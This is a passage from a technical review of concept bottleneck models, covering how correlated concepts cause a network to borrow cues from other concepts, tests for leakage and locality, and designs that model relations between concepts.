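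Separate networks did not help the correlated pair. In the cylinder–icosphere data, accuracy on the cylinder rose by 14.3 points while accuracy on the icosphere fell by 15.7. Since both networks train on the same images with the same labels, they are two attempts at the same task. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the usual bird data would need 112 networks. Heidemann and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some real-time uses, but think the extra computation is acceptable in areas such as medical imaging.

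### Three checks for borrowed cues

Most real data sets don't come with an uncorrelated test set. Heidemann and colleagues therefore proposed three other ways to check whether a network has learned a concept:

- **Concept removal.** Erase the concept from images in which the network correctly reported it, and count how often the output changes to "absent". This is simple for generated scenes, but photographs usually need editing by hand.
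- **The pointing game.** Draw a heat map for the output, and count how often its highest point lies on the concept. This requires an outline of the concept in each image. The researchers advise caution because such maps can be unreliable.
- **Matched and mismatched accuracy.** Compare the network's accuracy on test images that contain both concepts or neither with its accuracy on images that contain only one. The two should be similar if the other concept has no influence. A strong correlation may leave few mismatched images to test, or none.

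The checks were tried on a network trained with half the data and a correlation of 0.89 between torus and icosphere. The uncorrelated test images had already shown that this network was poor at recognising icospheres. All three checks revealed the problem, but an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data did not.

That is encouraging, but the result comes from one network with a known fault. Researchers would need to run the checks on many networks, including sound ones, to find out how often the checks miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

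### Birds and traffic signs

On CUB, the bird photographs described earlier, Heidemann and colleagues trained five networks on the usual 112 attributes. The strongest positive correlations were between the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Attributes that exclude each other, such as small and medium size, had strong negative correlations. As the correlation between two attributes rose, the networks became less accurate on mismatched photographs. When the correlation was negative, they were less accurate on matched photographs than on mismatched ones.

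The evidence is much better for positive correlations than for negative ones, because 119 pairs had correlations above 0.6 and only one had a correlation below −0.6. The species-level labels also limit the comparison, since a network that recognises the species can be right about mismatched birds too. A small gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the concept, though a large gap is a warning sign.

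Erasing parts of a bird from a photograph gave more direct evidence, though only from one example. After the researchers erased the bill, a network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of these three attributes with high confidence after they erased the whole head.

The second collection contained 50,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. It had no concept labels, so the researchers defined 43 concepts, such as colours, shapes, numbers and symbols, and assigned them to the classes. Many concepts, such as the octagonal shape and the word "stop", occur on only one type of sign. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough matched and mismatched images for a comparison. The trend across those 18 pairs appeared to be the same as for the bird images, but the margins of error were wide.

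Of the 18 pairs, the numbers 1 and 2 had the highest correlation, at 0.64. In this collection, a 1 appears on speed limits of 100 and 120, and a 2 on limits of 20 and 120. The networks were less accurate on mismatched signs than on matched ones only for "2", which suggested that they had learned "1" properly but not "2". Erasing the digits suggested almost the opposite, since erasing the 1 changed neither output much, while erasing the 2 changed both.

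Heidemann and colleagues think that other correlated features may explain the conflict. For example, a network could recognise the whole number on a speed limit sign, or another of its features, and comparing only two concepts can't detect that the network is using a third. The five networks also differed a lot in how they responded to the missing 2, and in some of them neither digit seemed to matter.

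### Giving mismatched images more weight

The second remedy was to multiply the loss on mismatched images, so that mistakes on them cost more during training. Heidemann and colleagues tried a range of weights on networks trained for a single concept. These are the improvements they report on uncorrelated test images:

| Concept | Correlated with | Correlation | Before | After | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
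| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

In the "before" column, the error rate for the icosphere rises from 6.6% to 28.1% as the correlation increases from 0.88 to 0.94 and the share of mismatched images halves from 6% to 3%. Weighting removed about half of the error at 0.88 and about a third at 0.94. None of the networks did as well as those trained on uncorrelated data. The weights were chosen from curves of accuracy on the uncorrelated test images, so someone without such images would have to choose a weight another way.

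At a correlation of 1 there are no mismatched images to weight. Real data would complicate weighting further, because they usually contain many correlated pairs and a photograph can be mismatched for one pair and matched for another. Heidemann and colleagues tested weighting only on scenes with one correlated pair, and they call the results initial. In their other synthetic experiments, they followed only one pair of shapes over the full range of correlations, trained only three networks per data set, and used scenes far simpler than photographs.

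### The same experiment with text

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They set the correlation between positive sentiment and science at values from 0 to 1 by repeating some sentences more often than others. They then trained linear probes on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They tested the probes on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and scored each probe by the correlation between its output and the true label.

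The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. In a second run, which correlated past tense with passive voice, the scores dropped sharply at correlations of 0.9 and above. The experiment tested no correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, so it can't show exactly where the decline begins.

This may not be the same threshold as in the torus experiment, because the two tasks differ. ResNet-18 had to learn to recognise an icosphere from the correlated images. A language model has already learned a great deal about sentiment and subject matter from other text, so a probe only has to find the right combination of its activations. The two studies also used different scores and very different amounts of data.

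Mueller and colleagues compared the probes with sparse autoencoders, which learn, without concept labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Probes recovered the concepts better at correlations up to 0.9. However, one type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between the activations of two sentences, kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1. This is consistent with the argument that labels can't separate two concepts that always occur together, because the method relies on an additional assumption about how concepts change between sentences. Mueller and colleagues also say that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without making assumptions.

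The researchers conclude that, with the best method, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. That conclusion applies to finding a concept in the activations. But when they changed the autoencoder feature most closely associated with one concept, the model's internal signals for several other concepts usually changed too. The pattern was much the same whether the training correlation was 0.1 or 0.9, so uncorrelated data would probably not have prevented it. The study's sentences came from a simple grammar with only four concepts, and ordinary text could be harder.

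### What other controlled data sets vary

Other researchers have built data sets with adjustable correlations but tested fewer levels. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses cartoon birds in which each type of beak has a 70% chance of coming with a particular type of tail. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared a low and a high setting on three synthetic data sets. One of their measures of leakage between concepts is how much more information two concept outputs carry about each other than the true labels do.

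Some of their clearest results come from the low-correlation setting, where they trained two bottleneck models on images of simple 3D shapes. Both models predicted all the concepts and the final answer almost perfectly. When every concept value was replaced with the true one, the first model did as well as it could have, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of that. Leakage can therefore be severe even when the labels are not strongly correlated, here because training put very little weight on the concept loss.

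Parisini and colleagues found that leaked information about the final answer generally did more harm than leaked information about other concepts. With only two settings, they could not show how either kind of leakage grows with correlation. The measure of leakage between concepts can also miss a network that swaps two concepts. If a network used habitat to predict "dark wings" and wings to predict "water", the two outputs would share as much information as the labels do, and the score would be zero.

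Another approach is to leave the training data alone and break up the usual combinations in the test images. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute changed. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model still reported a blue crown, and its full list of concepts was exactly the one for an ordinary blue jay. Bottleneck models in general could not reliably detect the changed attributes. Alshami and colleagues have since included the pictures in their set of tests. Bader and colleagues' results show that networks trained on CUB depend on familiar combinations of attributes. They can't show how strong a correlation has to be before this happens, because CUB's correlations are fixed.

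The most flexible of these tools is a pair of synthetic benchmarks from *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026). In one, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. Users can set how often each robot appears, so they could produce any correlation between, for example, knees and antennae. The reported experiments vary the list of concepts, the source of the labels, the accuracy of the person correcting them and the resolution of the images, but none uses the frequency setting to control correlation.

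By default, the robots include every combination of parts, so the network can't use the other parts to predict whether a robot has knees. The images were too small for the network to detect knees, and its accuracy on that concept was no better than chance, which made the problem easy to notice. A strong correlation between knees and a clearly visible part could have hidden the failure.

Skirzyński and colleagues found other problems that don't require correlated concepts. When the list of concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes, correcting every listed concept brought accuracy to 92% on robots with familiar feet but only 77% on the rest. They also found leakage in models whose concept labels came from automated tools. Replacing a model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers reduced accuracy about as much as replacing them with the true values, so the model's predictions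 depended on more than those answers.

In the second benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each row, column and block. These concepts are correlated because half the boards are valid and satisfy all 27. But the standard bottleneck model in this test computes each concept only from the digits in the relevant row, column or block, so it cannot judge a row from the rest of the board. The benchmark, as Skirzyński and colleagues ran it, therefore does not test whether a network would take that shortcut.

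## How can one tell whether a concept output relies on another concept's features?

To tell whether a concept output relies on another concept's features, researchers estimate which pixels influenced the output, change parts of the image to see whether the output changes, or measure how much information the outputs carry about one another. Accuracy on photographs from the same source as the training data isn't enough, because a "dark wings" output that depends on water is right whenever wings and habitat agree. Heidemann and colleagues' three checks were simple versions of such tests, tried on a single network. Larger studies show more clearly what each kind of test requires and which faults it can miss.

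### Heat maps

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew heat maps, or saliency maps, for bottleneck models trained on CUB. Their main method, integrated gradients, changes a baseline image step by step into the photograph and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. With both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. Two other mapping methods also failed to highlight the leg.

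These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Some methods produce similar maps even when a network's weights are random.

A map can also look right by accident. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Jack Furby and colleagues found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. Someone who looked at only one map might think the network had used the right part of the bird, even though it had used the same pixels for several other concepts.

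*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the training data caused the problem, using 10,000 generated images of three playing cards each, with the individual cards as concepts. When the card combinations varied widely, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance (the evidence in favour of "present") on the correct card, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread over the three cards.

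In another version, the images showed only six fixed hands. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together. Most maps did not fall on the correct card. The four of clubs, which appeared in two hands with different cards, was an exception. Yet concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the versions with varied combinations.

The good heat maps for varied hands suggest that the data, and not just the mapping method, caused some of the poor maps for birds. But Furby and colleagues used a different method from Margeloiu's, so the comparison is indirect. A heat map also can't show which of two correlated concepts an output relies on when both occupy the same pixels, as the colour and pattern of a wing do.

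### Changing the background

The results of Koh and colleagues' changed-background test, described earlier, seem more favourable. When the backgrounds were shuffled, bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network, and got only 6.9% to 7.2% of concept labels wrong.

In training, each species had its own background and all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so a network could have predicted every concept from the background alone. After the backgrounds were shuffled, such a network would have predicted the features of another species and made more mistakes than the bottleneck models did. This is evidence that the bottleneck models did not rely entirely on the background.

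Testing the networks on birds moved to new scenes does not show that they used the correct part of the bird. The researchers moved each bird in one piece, so the change would not have affected a network that inferred tail colour from the head or from the species as a whole. The maps that covered the whole bird are consistent with the test's result.

The concept errors also need careful interpretation. They were about twice the 3.1% to 3.4% the models had reached on the original photographs, but in the new images the birds were cut-outs and their backgrounds had changed since training. Most labels are "absent", so an average error of 7% could hide a much higher error rate on features that were present. The models' main advantage over the ordinary network was in naming the species, which also depends on their second stage. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts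 and on what changes between training and testing.

### Changing the rest of the image

Raman and colleagues tested more directly whether a concept output responds to the wrong part of an image. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of features that fully determines the concept, such as the pixels of the wing for "dark wings". An output respects locality if nothing outside that region affects it. They propose three measures:

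- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in the output that anyone can cause by altering pixels outside the region. The researchers search for the worst alteration with an optimiser.
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference between the output for one image and the output for any other real image with the same label for that concept.
- **Locality masking** compares the average change in the output when the researchers hide the concept's own region with the change when they hide the region of an unrelated concept.

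If $g_j(x)$ is the output for concept $j$ on image $x$, and there are $k$ concepts, the first two measures have the form

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'}\;\bigl|\,g_j(x')-g_j(x)\,\bigr|$$

For locality leakage, $x'$ can be any image that matches $x$ inside the region of concept $j$. For locality intervention, $x'$ must come from the data set and have the same label as $x$ for concept $j$.

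The first and third measures require the position of each concept in the image, while locality intervention requires only labels. For the three imaginary predictors of "dark wings" described earlier, locality intervention gives 0.90 for the one that responds only to water, 0.15 for the one that responds slightly to water and 0 for the one that responds only to the wing. But a network that used only the wing could also score badly by misreading one shaded wing, because the two images must have the same wing label but can have different wing pixels.

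#### Scenes with independent concepts

Raman and colleagues first used generated scenes with one, two, four or eight positions and a triangle or a square at each position. Each position had two concepts, "is a square" and "is a triangle". The shapes at different positions were independent, so a network gained nothing by using the shape at one position to predict the shape at another.

All the networks predicted the concepts perfectly, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse even with the same number of parameters, although this pattern did not hold for plain fully connected networks. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered images did not bring leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

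These figures describe the worst case. An optimiser can find pixel patterns that would never occur in a real scene, so high leakage does not prove that a network normally uses the other shapes. The masking results for the same scenes suggest that the standard network mostly did not:

| Model | Images | Locality leakage | Change when own region is hidden | Change when unrelated region is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
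| Standard bottleneck | Shapes | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding | Shapes | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Probabilistic | Shapes | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Standard bottleneck | CUB | not measured | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Standard bottleneck | COCO | not measured | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the shape scenes, half of the concepts are present. If a network answered "absent" whenever it couldn't find a shape, hiding that shape would change half of its outputs from 1 to 0, an average change of 0.5. The standard network's average change was exactly 0.5, and hiding an unrelated shape had little effect.

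The concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector, and the probabilistic model uses a distribution over vectors. Raman and colleagues recommend these designs partly because the designs had lower locality leakage. But both models did much worse than the standard network on the masking test, since hiding an unrelated shape changed their outputs almost as much as hiding the relevant one. The same models can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

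#### Masking in photographs

On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out a disc around the centre of a body part, except for pixels closer to another part. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the concepts were ten kinds of object, and the researchers blacked out the box around an object.

Even a perfect predictor would score low on the first CUB measure, where the figure was 0.113, because hiding a wing that isn't red should not change the answer to "red wing?". If nine labels in ten are "absent", as mentioned earlier for the bird data, a perfect predictor that answers "absent" for any hidden part would score about 0.1. The second figure, 0.107, is stronger evidence of a problem. It should be close to zero, but hiding an unrelated part affected a concept almost as much as hiding the part it describes.

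In one example, hiding a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. Hiding the belly changed predictions about the back by 0.10 on average. Raman and colleagues think the network infers the colour of one part from the others. Filling the discs with average values instead of black gave similar results, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that black discs disrupt the network in general. The difference between the two COCO figures is larger, which may be because a bowl and a spoon vary more independently than two parts of a bird. Still, hiding an unrelated object had about two-thirds of the effect of hiding the right one.

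#### More combinations in training

Raman and colleagues also varied the number of concept combinations in the training data, from a quarter of those available to all of them. Locality intervention fell on all three data sets as the number increased. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for the scenes with eight shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

This agrees with the playing-card results and with Theorem 6.1, which describes how a network can predict one concept from others. But the researchers created the smaller training sets by discarding every image with an excluded combination. On CUB, where all birds of a species have the same labels, this meant removing whole species. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having more data rather than more combinations. An experiment that held the number of images constant would separate the two effects.

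### Measuring information in the outputs

Another approach compares the information in the outputs with the information in the true labels, without changing the images. The entropy $H(a)$ measures uncertainty about $a$ in bits, and is 1 for a yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$.

Parisini and colleagues use these quantities to define two scores. Let $c_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ the network's output for it, and $y$ the final answer, such as the species. Write $u(a)=I(a;y)/H(y)$ for the fraction of the uncertainty about $y$ that knowing $a$ removes. The concept-task leakage of concept $i$ is

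$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=u(\hat c_i)-u(c_i)$$

Negative results count as zero, so the score is positive only when the output carries more information about the final answer than the true label does. To compare two concepts, the researchers scale the information they share by their entropies. The result, $s(a,b)=I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, is 1 when each determines the other. The inter-concept leakage between concepts $i$ and $j$, again with negative results counted as zero, is

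$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=s(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-s(c_i,c_j)$$

Subtracting the second term prevents the score from penalising a network merely because the labels are correlated.

Margeloiu and colleagues showed how large the first kind of leakage can be by training bottleneck models, each with just one concept, on knee X-rays. Given only the true value of its concept, a model predicted severity with a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept value must have contained extra information about severity.

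#### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, had proposed two earlier scores. To compute the oracle impurity score, they train a small network for every pair of concepts to predict the true label of concept $j$ from the output for concept $i$. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. They then repeat this using the true label of concept $i$ as the input. If $\pi(\hat c,c)$ and $\pi(c,c)$ are the two resulting tables of AUC values, the score is

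$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\bigl\lVert \pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\bigr\rVert_F$$

The double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 0 means that each output predicts every label exactly as well as the corresponding true label would.

The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread over several outputs. For each concept, one discards every output whose correlation with that concept's label exceeds a threshold, then measures how well the remaining outputs together predict the label. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and thresholds. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining outputs carry no information about the label. Unlike the oracle score, it does not subtract the value that the true labels would give, so a correlation between the labels can raise it even for a pure representation.

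Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the scores on two versions of artificial outputs for five concepts. Both versions used a number from 0.95 to 1 for "present" and a number from 0 to 0.05 for "absent", so both were perfectly accurate. In the pure version, the number was random within its range. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so one output was enough to work out all five concepts. The oracle score was 4.7% for the pure version and 22.6% for the impure one, and the niche score was 66% and 72%. Four standard measures of disentanglement hardly differed between the two versions.

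In another experiment, the researchers gave images of simple shapes a background colour that matched the final answer 75% of the time. A bottleneck model trained on these images still predicted the concepts accurately when the colours were removed, but it often got the final answer wrong. Its impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained on the original images. They suspect that its concept outputs also encoded the colour.

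#### Disagreements about what the scores measure

Parisini and colleagues found the oracle score unreliable. It varied a lot when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks. It was also well above zero for hard bottleneck models, which the researchers count as free of leakage by definition. These models train the two stages independently and pass only yes-or-no values between them.

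That definition works for extra information that the final answer could use, but not for cues borrowed from another concept. For example, a hard model can output "dark wings" whenever it detects water, so its yes-or-no output depends entirely on the habitat. An oracle score above zero for a hard model is therefore not always a false alarm, although it probably reflects measurement noise when the concept predictors are accurate.

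Parisini and colleagues checked their own scores against the correction-based test they had used on the 3D shapes, which measures how far a model falls short of its best possible accuracy when it receives the true concept values. Across eight data sets, the correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concept-task leakage, from 0.41 to 0.86 for inter-concept leakage, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle score. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a large shortfall always indicates leakage, but a small one does not rule it out.

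Replacing concept outputs with true concept labels can't reveal whether an independently trained model predicts one concept from another's features. The model's second stage was trained on true labels, so its accuracy when given them doesn't depend on which pixels the first stage used.

The impurity scores also do not measure locality. Raman and colleagues applied them to networks of different depths trained on the scenes with two shapes. The oracle score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the niche score between 0.41 and 0.47 at every depth, while locality leakage varied widely. The impurity scores measure outputs on ordinary images, and those outputs were correct.

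### A blind spot when concepts always occur together

Return to the 1,000 photographs in which the wing and habitat labels agree 90% of the time. Suppose that the habitat output is always correct and the wing output copies it. The two outputs are identical, so the first term of inter-concept leakage is 1. The true labels share

$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1=0.531 \text{ bits}$$

The inter-concept leakage score is therefore 1 − 0.531 = 0.469. If the labels always agree, they share 1 bit, and the score is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a perfect network, even though the wing output is still a copy of the habitat output.

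The next table shows the results of several tests on this copied output at different label correlations, φ. The results assume an output of 0.95 for water and 0.05 for land. The last column is for an output that depends only on the wing and is "light" when the wing is hidden.

| Test | Also needs | φ = 0 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.98 | φ = 1 | Wing-only output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same source | labels | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
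| Inter-concept leakage | labels | 1 | 0.469 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle impurity score | labels, small networks | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Locality intervention, wing output | labels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall after corrections, independent training | labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change when the wing is hidden | position of the wing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | mismatched photographs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

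The network behaves the same in every φ column, but inter-concept leakage and the oracle score shrink as the correlation rises. A low score is therefore weakest as evidence against copying when the data is highly correlated, which is also when training is least able to prevent copying. Locality intervention stays at 0.90 because it takes the largest difference, so one mismatched photograph of each kind is enough. With no mismatched photographs, it falls to zero too.

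Computing the leakage scores on a balanced test set would solve this problem. The copied output would then have an inter-concept leakage of 1, whatever the correlation in training. When no mismatched photographs exist, testing the network requires altered images. Hiding the wing shows that the output doesn't depend on the wing, but not what it depends on instead. The network might be using the water, the shape of the bird or something that no label describes.

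### How things stand in 2026

Researchers still haven't settled on a standard test. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage with the oracle and niche scores, despite the earlier criticism of both. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses the two leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues, with a slightly different normalisation that gives the same 0.469 in the example above. It also turns concept-task leakage into a loss that training reduces. A low concept-task score then partly reflects that training, so the concepts still need a separate test.

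The evidence also comes from a narrow range of data. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on bottleneck models since 2020 used CUB, a dataset they list as having noisy and missing concept labels.

Newer models often use automatically generated concept labels, which makes testing harder. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined a method that labels each concept only on images of the species it is assigned to, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. When they replaced the concept names with random words, the model still classified birds nearly as well as an ordinary network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction.

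In the same March 2026 paper, De Santis and colleagues say that the field still has no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations. They say this is because only the final layer of a bottleneck model is interpretable, while the part that predicts the concepts remains a black box. Their own concept predictors had an average AUC of 90% on CUB, measured against labels from a language model, but they note that such a high score shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

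## Is it always a mistake to predict one concept from another?

People routinely use the features of one concept to predict another, which the tests above count as a fault. A birdwatcher who sees grey wings and a grey back will guess that a tail hidden behind a branch is grey too, and will usually be right. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) cites cognitive science that treats relations between concepts as part of human reasoning, and argues that models should use these relations too.

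### What models gain from correlations

In most bottleneck models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik instead fill in each uncorrected concept from the corrected ones that most often accompanied it in the training labels. On CUB, this improved the final answers when experts had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Outside that range, there were either too few corrections to infer from or too few concepts left to infer. A model trained for 50 passes through the data did better with this method than one trained for 100 passes without it.

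The relations had to come from the labels: when the researchers took them from the models' internal representations of the concepts, accuracy on CUB fell by up to 10%. Those representations can fail to reflect even perfect correlations. In a set of handwritten digits where each digit always had its own colour, a concept embedding model failed to place the matching digit and colour closest together for 13% of the concepts.

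In a second experiment with coloured digits, Raman and colleagues varied the correlation by giving digits their assigned colour in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of images and a random colour in the rest. As this share rose, concept embedding models became more accurate on the concepts, on the final task and after corrections. The researchers explain that a model can then predict the number from the colour, which gives it two sources of information.

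However, a network that predicted the digit from colour alone would show the same improvement. If the random colours were spread evenly over all ten, it would be right on 82% of images at a share of 80%, and on all of them at 100%. On images with independent colours, it would be right 10% of the time in both cases. The experiment's results don't include accuracy on such images, so they can't distinguish a network that uses colour to help identify ambiguous digits from one that ignores shape. In the torus and icosphere experiment, which did use uncorrelated test images, strong correlation lowered accuracy.

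### Models that represent relations between concepts

Some newer models include relations between concepts in their design. In 2024, Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced stochastic bottleneck models, which use a multivariate Gaussian distribution to describe how the concepts' logits vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the model shifts that concept's logit and adjusts the others according to their covariances.

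Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaces the Gaussian with a set of hidden profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. The model first estimates how likely each profile $k$ is for the image, written $\pi_k(x)$. Within a profile it treats the concepts as independent, so the probability of a full list of concepts $c$ is

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\prod_j p(c_j\mid k,x)$$

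A correction changes the weights of the profiles by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two profiles, and dark wings and water each have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If a blurred photograph gives each profile a weight of 0.5, the probability of water is 0.5. When a user confirms that the wings are dark, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of water rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

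Park compared the two designs against a hard bottleneck model, which treats the concepts as independent given the image. The stochastic model in this table estimates a separate covariance matrix for each image. The corrections start with the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain.

| Model on CUB | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
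| Hard bottleneck | 95.2% | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic | 95.4% | 69.9% | 87.5% |
| Latent class | 96.1% | 72.4% | 96.9% |

The benefit is probably exaggerated on CUB, because its labels are species-level, so a few true values can narrow down the species and, with it, every other concept. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the differences were smaller. Accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrections was 81.9% for the hard model, 83.0% for the stochastic one and 84.5% for the latent class model. The stochastic results come from a paper that proposes a competing method.

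A model that uses a user's corrections to update other concepts also spreads the user's mistakes. When Park made 20% of the users' answers on CUB wrong and the models treated every answer as correct, the latent class model averaged 82.3%, slightly below the hard model's 83.0%. When the latent class model accounted for the known error rate, its average rose to 93.7%, because an answer that conflicted with the others then had less effect.

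#### Tests for leakage

A model that relates concepts to one another might pass extra information about the final answer through them. Park tested for this in two ways:

- The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The concepts still occur together as before, but they no longer describe the images, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. The latent class and hard models stayed at or near chance. The stochastic model reached 5% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. A label-free model, which uses continuous concept scores derived from an image-and-text network, reached 65%.
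- The second test replaces all of a trained model's concept predictions with the true values. Accuracy rose for the latent class, stochastic and hard models and fell sharply for the label-free one.

These results are good evidence that the latent class model's concepts do not carry hidden information about the final answer. They do not show which part of the image each concept comes from. A "dark wings" output that copies the habitat would pass both tests, because shuffling removes the labels' link to the lake as well as to the wing, and supplying true values bypasses the faulty output.

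The design doesn't prevent such copying either. In Park's model, the probability of dark wings depends on the profile weights and a separate wing score, both computed from the same image features. Training fits them to the labels together, so the wing score itself can depend on water.

### Is some leakage benign?

Another defence of extra information is that lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a model must recognise reptiles but "scales" is not on its list, the listed concepts may not be enough. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models then need a way to pass on information that no pure representation of the listed concepts could contain.

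He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the final answer and $c$ the true concept labels. Split the model's representation of each concept into a part $\bar c_i$, which a correction changes, and a remainder $r_i$. Write $r$ for all the remainders together, $\hat c_{-i}$ for the representations of the other concepts and $c_{-i}$ for their true labels. A bar inside the brackets means "given what is already known". The conditions are

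$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(y;r\mid c)\approx I(y;x\mid c)$$

$$\text{localization:}\quad I(y;\bar c_i\mid r_i,\hat c_{-i})\approx I(y;c_i\mid c_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information in the image that helps predict the answer but is missing from the labels. Localization means that the part a user can correct adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

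To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong final answers when the model is given the true value of every listed concept. He tested it on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. With the added loss, one model with 500 unlabelled units alongside its 22 concept outputs identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model. Its concept predictions were almost as good (an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%). Correcting those predictions also improved its final answers, but did not help some leaky models trained without the loss.

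He then compared how the two models used their concepts. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the second stage. On average, the lists from the leaky and independent models shared 4.3 entries, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This is strong evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it does not show that it is acceptable for a "wing colour" output to depend on habitat. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcut learning aside, calling concerns about it legitimate but not specific to concept-based models. His measures would not detect shortcuts anyway, because the AUC comes from the usual CUB test photographs, where the familiar combinations still occur, and the second-stage weights show which concept outputs affect the answer but not which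 pixels affect those outputs.

The definition of localization has a similar gap when wings and habitat always agree. A wing output that copies the habitat then satisfies the definition, because neither concept adds information once the other is known, so both sides of the condition are zero. The successful model also didn't need impure concept outputs, because it had 500 other units for the missing information. An incomplete concept list is therefore a reason to add a separate channel, but not to let the "dark wings" output represent something else.

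#### Corrections that make predictions worse

Four months later, Espinosa Zarlenga was a co-author of a paper that found the two conditions inadequate even for corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the change in average loss:

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing$$

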